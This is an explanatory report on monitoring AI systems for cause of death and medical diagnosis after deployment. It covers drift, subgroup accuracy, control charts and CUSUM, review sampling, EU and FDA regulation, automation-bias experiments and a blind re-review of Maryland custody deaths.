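No laboratory test can independently confirm the manner of death a system proposes. Toxicology can establish that a farmer swallowed insecticide, but not whether he meant to. The best available standard is probably a panel of examiners who each judge the complete file separately, without seeing the system's draft or the original ruling. Where they disagree, the audit should record the manner as uncertain instead of scoring the system against the majority vote.

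## How can a system be monitored once it is in use?

An audit before use measures a system on one set of files, but an office's work keeps changing. A new insecticide reaches the market, a laboratory closes, or examiners stop performing autopsies on suspected overdoses, as New York City's did. Researchers call these changes drift, whether they affect the kinds of cases a system receives or the way findings relate to the right answer. Monitoring has to detect drift and show which groups of cases the system handles worse as a result.

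Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). According to the same paper, checking performance for each subgroup is difficult because there are few correct answers to compare the system's output against once it is in use.

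### Three signals

An office can watch the cases that come in, the answers the model gives, and the errors that later evidence reveals.

| Signal | Example | What it can reveal | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | Share of rural files without toxicology | A change in case mix or record-keeping | Days |
| Model outputs | Share of rural deaths flagged as poisoning | A change in the cases or the software | Days to weeks |
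| Errors | Share of confirmed poisonings that the system missed | Whether accuracy has fallen, and for whom | Months, sometimes over a year |

Only errors measure the harm directly, but they take the longest to appear, because toxicology can take weeks or months and an inquest (a coroner's public hearing into a death) may come much later. Changes in the system's inputs and outputs appear sooner and help narrow down the cause. If the share of deaths flagged as poisoning falls while the incoming files look the same, a software update is a likely explanation. If errors rise while inputs and outputs both look normal, the meaning of the findings may have changed, for instance because a new drug leaves unfamiliar traces.

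The delay can also distort the error rate. Suppose a system is right about 95% of natural deaths and 70% of poisonings, and a tenth of deaths are poisonings and the rest are natural. An office that scores March's deaths in April has final answers mainly for the natural ones, so accuracy looks close to 95%. Once the toxicology results arrive, the figure for the same deaths falls to 92.5%. To avoid this, the office should group deaths by the month they occurred and score each month only when nearly all its cases are closed.

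Checks on incoming cases depend on accurate records. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, maintains the database behind a planned tool for ranking cases. Technical staff compare digital entries with the paper files every quarter, and supervisors make weekly spot checks for late updates. Staff still sometimes enter updates in batches, which makes some dates wrong by up to a week. A mortuary could check its toxicology fields in the same way, recording whether an empty field means a negative test or no test.

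### Why an overall score misleads

If poisonings rise from 10% to 30% of deaths, the overall accuracy of the system above falls from 92.5% to 87.5%, although the model is as good as before on each kind of death:

> 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.5%
>
> 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

The opposite mistake, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. Suppose accuracy on poisonings drops from 70% to 50% while poisonings fall from 10% to 5% of deaths. Overall accuracy then rises slightly, to 92.75%, and an alarm based on it would not go off. Overall accuracy also hid poor detection in the enlarged-heart model that Bissoto and colleagues studied. In one group of X-rays, the model was right 91% of the time but found only 15% of the enlarged hearts.

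Standardising removes the effect of case mix by applying the same fixed proportions in every period:

> standardised accuracy = sum, over all categories, of (fixed share of the category × current accuracy in the category)

With poisonings weighted at a fixed 10% of cases, the standardised figure stays at 92.5% after the rise in poisonings but falls to 90.5% after the drop in accuracy on them. The office still needs to publish the figure for each category, because a large failure in a small category barely changes even a standardised total.

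*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures for this calculation. The study tested a program from the company Aidoc that looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs, on CT scans. The program found 87.3% of the embolisms in emergency patients and 83.7% of those in outpatients. It found 89.7% of acute embolisms but only 65.3% of older ones. Acute cases made up 89.3% of the embolisms in emergency patients and 82.1% of those in outpatients.

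If the program detected each type equally well in both settings, this difference in case mix alone would give 87.1% for emergency patients and 85.3% for outpatients. Case mix can account for about half of the 3.6-point gap. The rest could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for outpatients runs from 78.5% to 88.6%.

Standardising works only for recorded categories. If poisonings in a district shift from a common insecticide to one absent from the model's training data, accuracy on "poisoning" will fall, and the standardised score will not show whether the new poison or a software fault is the cause. The fall is real in either case, and the office should investigate it.

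### Control charts and cumulative sums

Any monthly figure varies by chance, so an office needs a rule for when to react. A control chart plots the figure with limits around its usual value. For a proportion, the usual limits are:

> usual proportion ± 3 × √(usual proportion × (1 − usual proportion) ÷ number of cases)

If nothing has changed, a figure will fall outside these limits only about once in 370 months, provided each month has enough cases.

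Suppose an office handles 2,000 deaths a year, 200 of them rural. Poisonings make up a tenth of both rural and non-rural deaths. The system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other deaths, so it normally flags 12.5% of all deaths. With about 167 deaths a month, the limits for the monthly share are 4.8% and 20.2%. If the system stopped flagging rural deaths altogether, the office's overall share would fall only to 11.25%, well within the limits.

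A separate rural chart is not much better at first. With about 17 rural deaths a month, the lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no flags cannot set off the alarm. Chance alone would produce a month with no flags about one time in ten. The lower limit rises above zero only when each point covers at least 64 deaths, or nearly four months of data.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence from one case to the next instead of starting again each month. For missed poisonings, a simple version is:

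> new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

Each poisoning the system missed adds 2 to a running total, each one it found subtracts 1, and an alarm goes off when the total reaches 6. If the system misses 20% of poisonings, the total falls by an average of 0.4 per case and keeps returning to zero. If it misses 50%, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per case. Three misses in a row trigger an alarm, as does a longer run with frequent misses.

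| True share of poisonings missed | Average number of poisonings before an alarm | Time at 20 rural poisonings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (normal) | 91 | 4½ years |
| 30% | 30 | 1½ years |
| 50% | 10 | 6 months |

The chart detects a collapse fairly quickly and a moderate decline slowly. A lower alarm level would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. The times in the table apply only if the office eventually learns about every rural poisoning, including those the system missed.

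Setting the alarm level requires knowing the normal miss rate. If 30% is normal in a district, a chart designed for 20% will give a false alarm about once every 30 poisonings. This may partly explain why thresholds worked so unevenly across the simulated patients in the KAISEN test. Roy and colleagues describe their use of CUSUM as a first probe and note that few researchers have applied such methods to fairness in clinical AI. An office should set its alarm level from its own results and revise it as cases accumulate.

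### Estimating the base rate before the answers arrive

A change in the share of flagged deaths can give an early estimate of a change in the base rate. If the system's sensitivity and false positive rate are known, the estimate is:

> share of poisonings = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the system starts flagging 20% of rural deaths instead of 12.5%, and it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated share of poisonings is (20 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 20%, twice the previous 10%. For 200 deaths, chance variation in the number of flags gives this estimate a 95% range of about 13% to 27%.

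When a model returns probabilities, statisticians can use more of the information by repeating three steps:

1. Convert each death's probability to the current estimate of the base rate, using the odds rule for moving between city and village.
2. Average the converted probabilities, and take that average as the new estimate.
3. Return to the first step, and stop when the estimate no longer changes.

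Like the odds rule, both methods assume label shift, so they fail if poisonings start to look different. The estimate can then hide the fault that monitoring should reveal. Suppose rural poisonings double from 10% to 20% of deaths, but a new insecticide cuts the system's sensitivity to 50%. The system then flags 14% of rural deaths, and the formula estimates that 12% are poisonings, so the office would see only a small rise while the system missed half of the poisonings.

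Checking some of the answers protects against this. An office can combine a small reviewed sample with the outputs for all its deaths, a method known as prediction-powered inference:

> corrected share = share flagged among all deaths + average of (true answer − model's answer) among reviewed deaths

Each answer counts as 1 for poisoning and 0 for anything else. In the example office, the system flags 250 of the year's 2,000 deaths, or 12.5%. A review of 200 randomly chosen deaths would typically find four missed poisonings and nine false alarms. The correction is (4 − 9) ÷ 200, or −2.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimated share of deaths due to poisoning to 10%.

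The reviewed sample alone would give the same answer with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. Adding the model's outputs reduces the margin to 3.3, about as much as reviewing 70 more deaths would. A more accurate model would reduce it further, and a poor model would not bias the result, as long as the reviewed deaths are a random sample. An estimate for rural deaths requires a separate random sample of rural deaths, since the system's errors may differ for them.

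### Which cases to review

Reviewing flagged cases is useful, but it cannot uncover poisonings the system missed. Of the office's 200 rural deaths, the system flags 25, of which 16 are poisonings and nine are false alarms. An examiner who reviews all 25 learns that 64% of the flags are right but learns nothing about the four poisonings among the other 175 deaths.

A system that is getting worse can even look better in such a review. If an update made the system flag only nine rural deaths, eight of them correctly, 89% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 12 of the 20 poisonings. Complaints from relatives and corrections by the police have a similar weakness, because they reach the office only when someone outside it suspects something.

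The office therefore needs a random sample that includes unflagged deaths, with extra cases from groups that are small or poorly documented. In the overall estimate, each reviewed death then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

> weight = 1 ÷ probability of selection

Suppose the office reviews all 200 rural deaths and a random 200 of the 1,800 urban ones. Each reviewed rural death has a weight of 1 and each reviewed urban death a weight of 9. If reviewers find eight missed poisonings in the rural files and four in the urban ones, the estimated total is 8 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 44, or 2.2% of all deaths. Without weights, the figure would be higher, at 12 out of 400, or 3%, because rural deaths make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all deaths.

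Staff should select deaths at random when the bodies arrive, so that they can take blood samples before burial or cremation. As in an audit before use, the reviewer should not see the system's draft.

### A plan for one office

In this example, the office can afford 400 reviews a year, each consisting of toxicology and a second examiner's reading of the full file. The office wants to know whether the system finds rural poisonings as well as urban ones, of which it finds 80%. The last column gives the smallest gap between the two detection rates that a standard test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time. The figures are approximate, especially in the first row, which has only four rural poisonings.

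| Sampling plan | Reviews, rural and urban | Expected poisonings, rural and urban | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 deaths in their natural proportions | 40 and 360 | 4 and 36 | About 60 points |
| 400 deaths, including every rural one | 200 and 200 | 20 and 20 | About 42 points |
| Every death in the office | 200 and 1,800 | 20 and 180 | About 29 points |

The second plan makes better use of the same 400 reviews, but it would still miss most gaps that matter. The office could reliably tell 80% from 38%, but not from 60%. Even if it reviewed every death, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be 29 points, because there are just 20 rural poisonings to find.

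The office would need about 290 poisonings from each area to detect a gap of 10 points, the limit for rejecting a system in an earlier example. Collecting that many from its rural district would take more than 14 years.

The office can do somewhat better by comparing the rural result with a fixed standard instead of the urban sample. If it expects the system to find 80% of poisonings, it could set an alarm for any year in which the system finds 12 or fewer of the 20. A system that still meets the standard would trigger the alarm in about 3% of years. A system whose true sensitivity had fallen to 53% would trigger it about 80% of the time, so this rule detects a shortfall of about 27 points.

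Sharing results between offices is probably the most practical improvement. Five similar offices that followed the second plan would together have 100 poisonings from each area in a year and could detect a gap of about 18 points. A single office would need three years of results to detect a gap of about 24 points, and the software might change in the meantime. Pooling results assumes that the system behaves similarly in every office, so each office would still need to publish its own results.

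With so few poisonings, the office should not wait for a statistically significant result before it acts. It could check incoming files every week, chart the outputs each month, and review every missed poisoning closely as soon as it is discovered. A single miss may reveal a fault that an annual percentage would not, such as the system treating an empty toxicology field as a negative result.

Someone also needs the authority to respond to problems. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). A death investigation office could also plan to suspend a system for one group of cases, such as rural deaths without toxicology, while continuing to use it for others.

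### What hospitals have found

The study by Mansuri and colleagues evaluated two years of work with software already in use at 17 facilities in a large health system. The review was retrospective, so it did not provide live alerts. The researchers used a language model to extract the diagnosis from radiologists' reports on 30,678 scans, of which 3,279 showed an embolism.

The program found 86.8% of these embolisms, compared with 94.9% in the test of 499 cases that supported its clearance by the FDA. The company's summary of that test gave no results by patient group, clinical setting or location of the clot. Sensitivity for these embolisms differed little between patient groups. It was 88.5% for white patients, 85.9% for Black patients and 83.6% for Hispanic patients, and it differed by less than one point between women and men.

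The detection rate varied far more with the kind of clot. The program found 99.3% of saddle embolisms, large clots that straddle the main branching of the lung arteries, but only 72.9% of clots in the smallest branches examined. It was best at finding the clots that radiologists are least likely to miss. An audit limited to race, age and sex would not have shown its weakness in the smallest branches.

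Even with 17 facilities and two years of monitoring, estimates for small groups were imprecise. Sensitivity for outpatients aged 40 to 65 was 77.1%, with an interval from 67.4% to 86.2%. For outpatients under 40 it appeared to be 94.4%, but that figure came from 18 cases. A county mortuary therefore cannot expect to measure sensitivity precisely for such groups in one year.

A second Aidoc program looks for embolisms on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It found 336 of 457 embolisms (73.5%), compared with 89.7% in its clearance test. Some patients later had a dedicated scan for embolism, which is stronger evidence than the original report. The program had flagged 42 (69%) of the 61 embolisms that appeared in the original report and that the later scan confirmed.

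These results probably overstate how well both programs perform. The reference answers came mostly from radiologists' reports, so a clot that both the radiologist and the program missed counted as a correct negative. For the main program, the researchers also excluded 9,812 of 40,490 scans, about 24%, because the report was uncertain or the image quality was poor. FEAT's test set similarly excluded unclear cases.

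The drop in sensitivity from the clearance tests does not prove that the programs deteriorated. The clearance tests had a different mix of patients, and Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals had used the software version that the FDA cleared. An office can avoid part of this uncertainty by recording the software version with every output.

Monitoring by subgroup seems to be much rarer in death investigation. The published tests of cause-of-death systems covered earlier use past files or selected cases, and none tracks a system in routine use and reports results by district.

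### European rules

The European Union's AI Act addresses unrepresentative data in systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must also take account of the geographical setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers have to identify gaps in the data and look for likely biases, especially in feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

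The act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". A provider could decide that files from several cities represent a whole country, and a regulator might disagree. Technical standards should eventually make the requirement more precise, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

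The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for such plans. The European Commission's *Recital 155* mentions the risks of systems that keep learning as one reason for this duty.

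The monitoring duty in Article 72 does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. If police use a system in homicide investigations, its provider may therefore never receive the cases that would reveal its worst errors. The police would then have to do that part of the monitoring themselves.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the act and postponed their start from August 2026. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some law-enforcement tools, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market.

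It is unclear whether a system like FEAT would count as high-risk. Annex III covers tools that law-enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. The examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* include software that checks whether a video or document is genuine. The document excludes software that matches marks on bullets or reconstructs crime scenes, on the grounds that it does not assess reliability. Software that proposes a cause of death is not among the examples.

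A provider could argue that such software produces an opinion for an expert to check and does not judge the reliability of evidence. A regulator could reply that drafting an opinion on poisoning involves weighing the findings against each other, and that the opinion can decide whether a criminal case goes ahead. The product-safety route may not apply either, since a tool for examining the dead is not used to treat patients. The data and monitoring duties might therefore apply to a hospital's X-ray software but not to a mortuary's cause-of-death software.

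### American policy on medical devices

The FDA relies largely on guidance, which recommends practices without legally requiring them. Its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the document was still a draft and that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

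According to MedTech Dive, the director of the FDA's device centre said that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population and should validate them in that population. For a device sold nationwide, that population includes rural patients.

Manufacturers and the FDA's critics disagree about how much new regulation monitoring needs. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the manufacturers' argument that existing quality rules already cover complaints, feedback and faulty products. Those rules work well when a device visibly breaks, but less well when it misses a diagnosis and nobody notices, because nobody complains. Mansuri and colleagues call for mandatory, standardised surveillance after sale, and their results support at least the need for routine subgroup reports.

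The FDA also lets manufacturers plan some updates in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company can describe future changes, with performance requirements, in a "predetermined change control plan", then make those changes without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan could cover regular recalibration for different hospitals.

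The FDA is still extending its approach. In August, it asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI had been looking for hospitals to help develop the method. If these do not include small rural hospitals, the new monitoring data will leave such hospitals out, as many training sets do.

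### Forensic software in Britain and the United States

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code of practice, in force in England and Wales since October 2023, requires forensic providers to validate their methods, including software, for the criminal work it covers. The code has no legal force in Scotland, and an ordinary post-mortem for a coroner generally falls outside it unless someone suspects a crime. The farmer's post-mortem would fall outside it too, because the draft opinion of heart disease would help to keep the death out of the criminal system.

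The United States has no federal regulator for forensic software. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes a March 2024 White House memorandum that required federal agencies to test AI in real conditions and monitor it continually. A new administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept a monitoring requirement for uses it classifies as high-impact. Both versions apply to federal agencies, but most death investigation offices belong to counties or states.

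Courts provide another check because a judge can exclude expert evidence that rests on an unreliable method, but only if a death leads to a trial and a lawyer challenges the software. This check misses a poisoning that both the system and the examiner recorded as a natural death. For most American death investigation offices, monitoring therefore depends on state or county rules, the voluntary standards of accreditation bodies, and what the office demands in its contract with the supplier.

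## Does human review catch these errors?

Shen and colleagues rely on experts to catch FEAT's mistakes. Experts have an advantage over software because they can look for evidence that never reached the file. In the Montana prison death described earlier, the pathologist made phone calls and obtained the prison's video before he ruled out restraint as a cause. An examiner in the farmer's village could ask the farmer's family whether he had been spraying that week.

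A court also needs a person who can answer for the opinion. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, points out that an expert must show how the facts lead to the conclusion, disclose any gaps and defend the reasoning under questioning. Hudon accepts AI for sorting documents and building timelines, but sees too little evidence to let it shape the opinion. FEAT goes further than Hudon would allow by drafting the opinion and leaving the expert to check it.

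### What a reviewer needs

To find mistakes in a draft, a reviewer needs independent judgement, enough time, the authority to overrule the draft, and knowledge that the model lacks.

Suppose a model and an examiner, working separately, each miss 10 of a district's 30 poisonings. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only about three cases, and the office can find the other missed cases by testing every death on which they disagree. But if the examiner trained at the city institutes that supplied the model's files, both may miss the same ten, and review would catch none of them.

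Reviewers need time because omissions are hard to spot. In one comparison that Hudon cites, hospital discharge summaries by GPT-4 Turbo contained fewer invented facts than doctors' summaries (0.23 per summary against 0.31) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 against 0.86). A reviewer can look up a suspicious statement, but has to read the original records to notice that something is missing. A draft on the farmer that didn't mention the missing toxicology would still read smoothly.

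Reviewers need the authority to order tests. If a draft attributes a farmer's death to heart disease, an examiner who doubts it but has no budget for toxicology can change the wording but cannot find out whether the farmer swallowed insecticide.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should have trusted their own judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested for it in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of sudden breathing failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

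The clinicians saw predictions from a standard AI model for some cases and from a systematically biased model for others. Their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI, and 11.3 points lower with the biased model than without AI, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023).

The drop can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

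| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The early correct suggestions were meant to build trust. A model trained on imbalanced case files could build trust in the same way, by being right about the common causes of death that examiners see every week, and then be wrong about a rare one.

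Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Physicians who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free advice.

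Less experienced people seem more vulnerable to wrong AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, it reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior readers also gain the most from correct advice. A rural office with little expertise might therefore benefit most from a cause-of-death model on ordinary cases and suffer most from its mistakes on unusual ones.

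*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the model was wrong.

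The risk to a particular group of cases therefore depends on two rates:

> share of cases harmed = share with wrong advice × share of those in which the reviewer gives up a correct answer

Suppose a model is wrong about 30 of every 100 deaths like the farmer's. It would mislead reviewers in about three of the 100 if they gave up a correct answer as rarely as the lung pathologists did, and in about 11 if they were as easily swayed as the very experienced radiologists, whose accuracy fell by 37 points. A low rate of harm across all cases is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in a group for which the model is often wrong.

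Explanations have done little to help reviewers catch AI errors. They did not undo the harm from the biased model in the JAMA trial. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In the radiography study, heatmaps that highlighted parts of the image tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

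A convincing explanation can support the wrong conclusion. "The lungs are heavy with fluid, as in heart failure" is true of the farmer but does not rule out poisoning. A note that toxicology is missing would be more useful, but these studies instead tested explanations that pointed to features in an image.

These experiments involved clinicians, and forensic examiners might react differently. *From Counting Cells to Reconstructing Death* (Montana, D'Anna and colleagues, 2026) discusses automation bias in forensic work on tissue slides. It cites experiments on grading and diagnosis for the effect of AI advice, and proposes studies with forensic pathologists as future work. Outside information can influence forensic pathologists, since background details changed their rulings in the experiment that accompanied the Nevada study.

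### Who forms an opinion first

Several reviewers are not always better than one, as a famous fingerprint error shows. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a print from a plastic bag through its computer system, which returned 20 candidates. Three FBI examiners decided that the print belonged to one candidate, the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield, and a court-appointed examiner for the defence agreed. Spanish police later matched the print to another man. According to *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* (Hefetz, 2025), the FBI examiners had relied on the computer's list without a fully independent, blind re-examination.

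Hefetz distinguishes three ways of working with such software, adapting a scheme that Itiel Dror and Jennifer Mnookin proposed in 2010. In offloading, experts give the software routine tasks, such as searching a database, but make the judgements themselves. In partnership, people and software both contribute to the interpretation. In deference, which Hefetz calls "subservient use", people accept the output without examining it critically.

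An examiner might use FEAT only to search the medical literature, might revise its draft point by point, or might sign the draft unchanged at the end of a long day. Requiring an expert to review every output does not by itself prevent the third use.

The order of work can make deference less likely. The table compares four arrangements.

| Review design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
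| The examiner starts from the AI draft | It is quick | The draft can steer how the examiner reads the evidence |
| The examiner records an opinion before seeing the draft | The office can see what the examiner thought without AI | It takes longer, and the examiner may still switch to a wrong answer |
| A second examiner reads the file without seeing the draft or the first opinion | Disagreements reveal possible errors | It needs two examiners, and both may lack the same evidence |
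| The software refers only uncertain cases | It saves the most time | Confident errors go through |

Recording an opinion before seeing the AI draft resembles linear sequential unmasking, a method forensic scientists already use. As the National Academies describe it, examiners assess the most objective evidence before they learn details that might bias them, and they write down their conclusions at each stage. An office could treat the AI draft as one of those details and show it to examiners last.

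Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's draft reduces the draft's influence but does not remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

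It is unclear how much it matters for diagnosis whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that tested both orders. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone. Average accuracy cannot show how much the order matters for rare groups, because a design could raise the average and still let through most of the model's errors on village poisonings.

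A blind second reading protects independence best, but few offices could do one for every death, so existing schemes select cases. In Ontario, Canada, an expert committee must review deaths that involve force by police or a physical altercation with prison staff. It reviewed 21 cases in the year to March 2022. In South Australia, a second pathologist checks the reports on homicides, deaths in custody and deaths of children. Pathologists there said that fewer reports needed correction after the state introduced peer review. But these rules select deaths that look serious from the start, so the farmer's death would not qualify.

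### Referring uncertain cases

Suppose an office uses the model's confidence to select cases for review, and refers a death to an examiner only when the model gives its top answer a probability below 90%. The model trained on the hundred city files gives "heart disease" a probability of 95% for every death like the farmer's. The office would therefore refer none of these deaths, although 30 of every 100 in the village are poisonings.

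The rule fails because the model's confidence reflects the city's base rate. With the village's base rate, the model would give heart disease a probability of 70%, and the office would refer all 100 deaths. Raising the threshold to 96% would also refer all 100, but the office would then have to review many urban deaths that the model classifies correctly.

Montana and colleagues suggest additional grounds for referral. The software would withhold its answer if the material is poor, the case is unlike those used to validate the system, several separately trained models disagree, or the conclusion depends on missing evidence.

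Checking whether models disagree would not help the farmer if they were all trained on the same city files, because they would all return heart disease. A check for unfamiliar cases might also miss him, since heavy lungs are ordinary in a man of 60. The rule about missing evidence would work, because nobody can exclude poisoning without toxicology, however high the model's confidence score.

That rule would create a lot of work where records are poorest. If a district tests 30% of its rural deaths, as in the earlier invented example, the rule would require referring the other 70%. Another examiner who reads the same incomplete file may also choose heart disease, so referral has to lead to a blood test or further enquiries. If the office can afford only some of these tests, it should choose some of them at random, as in the monitoring plan described earlier.

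### Checks on the slide, the case and the claim

Montana and colleagues build these ideas into FORENS-AI, a proposal about software that analyses autopsy tissue. It has three checkpoints, called gates. The Slide Gate checks whether an image is good enough for the task, since tissue may have decomposed or the slide may be out of focus. The Case Gate compares results from all the dead person's slides with the autopsy, toxicology and circumstances, and separately lists supporting findings, contradictions and missing evidence.

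The Claim Gate limits what the software may conclude, using four levels:

1. Detection and measurement, such as "estimated narrowing of the artery is 78%".
2. Classification of tissue, such as a pattern that fits old scarring of the heart.
3. Conclusions about timing or mechanism, such as how long before death an injury occurred.
4. Organising all the evidence and ranking possible explanations for the cause or manner of death.

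The software needs separate, independent validation on comparable cases for each level, even if it succeeded at the previous one. An expert makes the final decision even at the fourth level.

The scheme fits the farmer's case well. Montana and colleagues give the example of software that recognises fluid in the lungs but cannot determine whether it came from heart failure, poisoning, attempts at resuscitation or the process of dying. Under the Claim Gate, such software could report the fluid but not "heart disease, natural". The examiner would also have to write down the question and the possible explanations before seeing any output, which makes it harder to overlook poisoning.

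Nobody has tested FORENS-AI as a whole, as Montana and colleagues acknowledge. They set no numerical thresholds and present it as a research proposal that offices should not yet adopt as a standard. They plan a multicentre study and suggest measuring how often the software's statements go beyond the evidence. A trial would also have to check how many useful findings the gates block. The proposal covers microscope slides, so applying it to a system like FEAT, which works from written files, would require further development.

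### Re-examining deaths in Maryland

Blind review can also reveal bias in the record itself. In 2021 David Fowler, Maryland's former chief medical examiner, testified for the defence at the trial of the police officer who killed George Floyd and classified the manner of Floyd's death as undetermined. More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of deaths in custody from Fowler's time in office, and the state commissioned one. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the results in May 2025.

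The designers started with 1,313 deaths in custody between 2003 and 2019. They searched the records for words associated with restraint, obtained 139 complete files, and excluded deaths without an autopsy or with an obvious other cause, such as a gunshot. This left 87 people who had collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint.

Twelve forensic pathologists, with an average of 14 years' experience, reviewed the cases. The organisers assigned three to each death, including at least one from the United States and one from abroad. They removed the original rulings, the names, and anything that might reveal the dead person's race. Reviewers saw most autopsy photographs only after recording an opinion, and then changed their view of the manner of death in 3.5% of reviews. The organisers could not hide police involvement, because details such as handcuffs revealed it.

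All three reviewers independently agreed on the manner of death in 38 cases. They met to discuss the other 49 and reached agreement in 36, leaving 13 unresolved. In the 74 cases where they agreed, their opinion matched the original ruling in 30 and differed in 44.

In 36 of the 44 disputed cases, the reviewers called the death a homicide, while the office had classified it as undetermined (29 cases), an accident (five) or natural (two). On a death certificate, homicide means that another person's deliberate act led to the death, whether or not that person intended to kill or committed a crime. The strongest evidence comes from the 21 cases in which all three reviewers chose homicide before any discussion could influence them.

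Among the deaths that the reviewers considered homicides, the office had ruled otherwise for 27 of 32 Black people (84%) and 9 of 16 white people (56%). It had ruled otherwise in 30 of 35 cases of restraint by police (86%) and 6 of 13 cases of restraint by others (46%). These gaps are consistent with racial and pro-police bias, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Jeff Kukucka, the psychologist who managed the audit, told CBS News that a retrospective audit cannot establish whether bias affected the rulings.

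The National Association of Medical Examiners declined an invitation to join the design team. The National Academies found the results worrying but cautioned that they may not be typical of restraint deaths, since this was the only audit of its kind and Fowler's testimony had prompted it.

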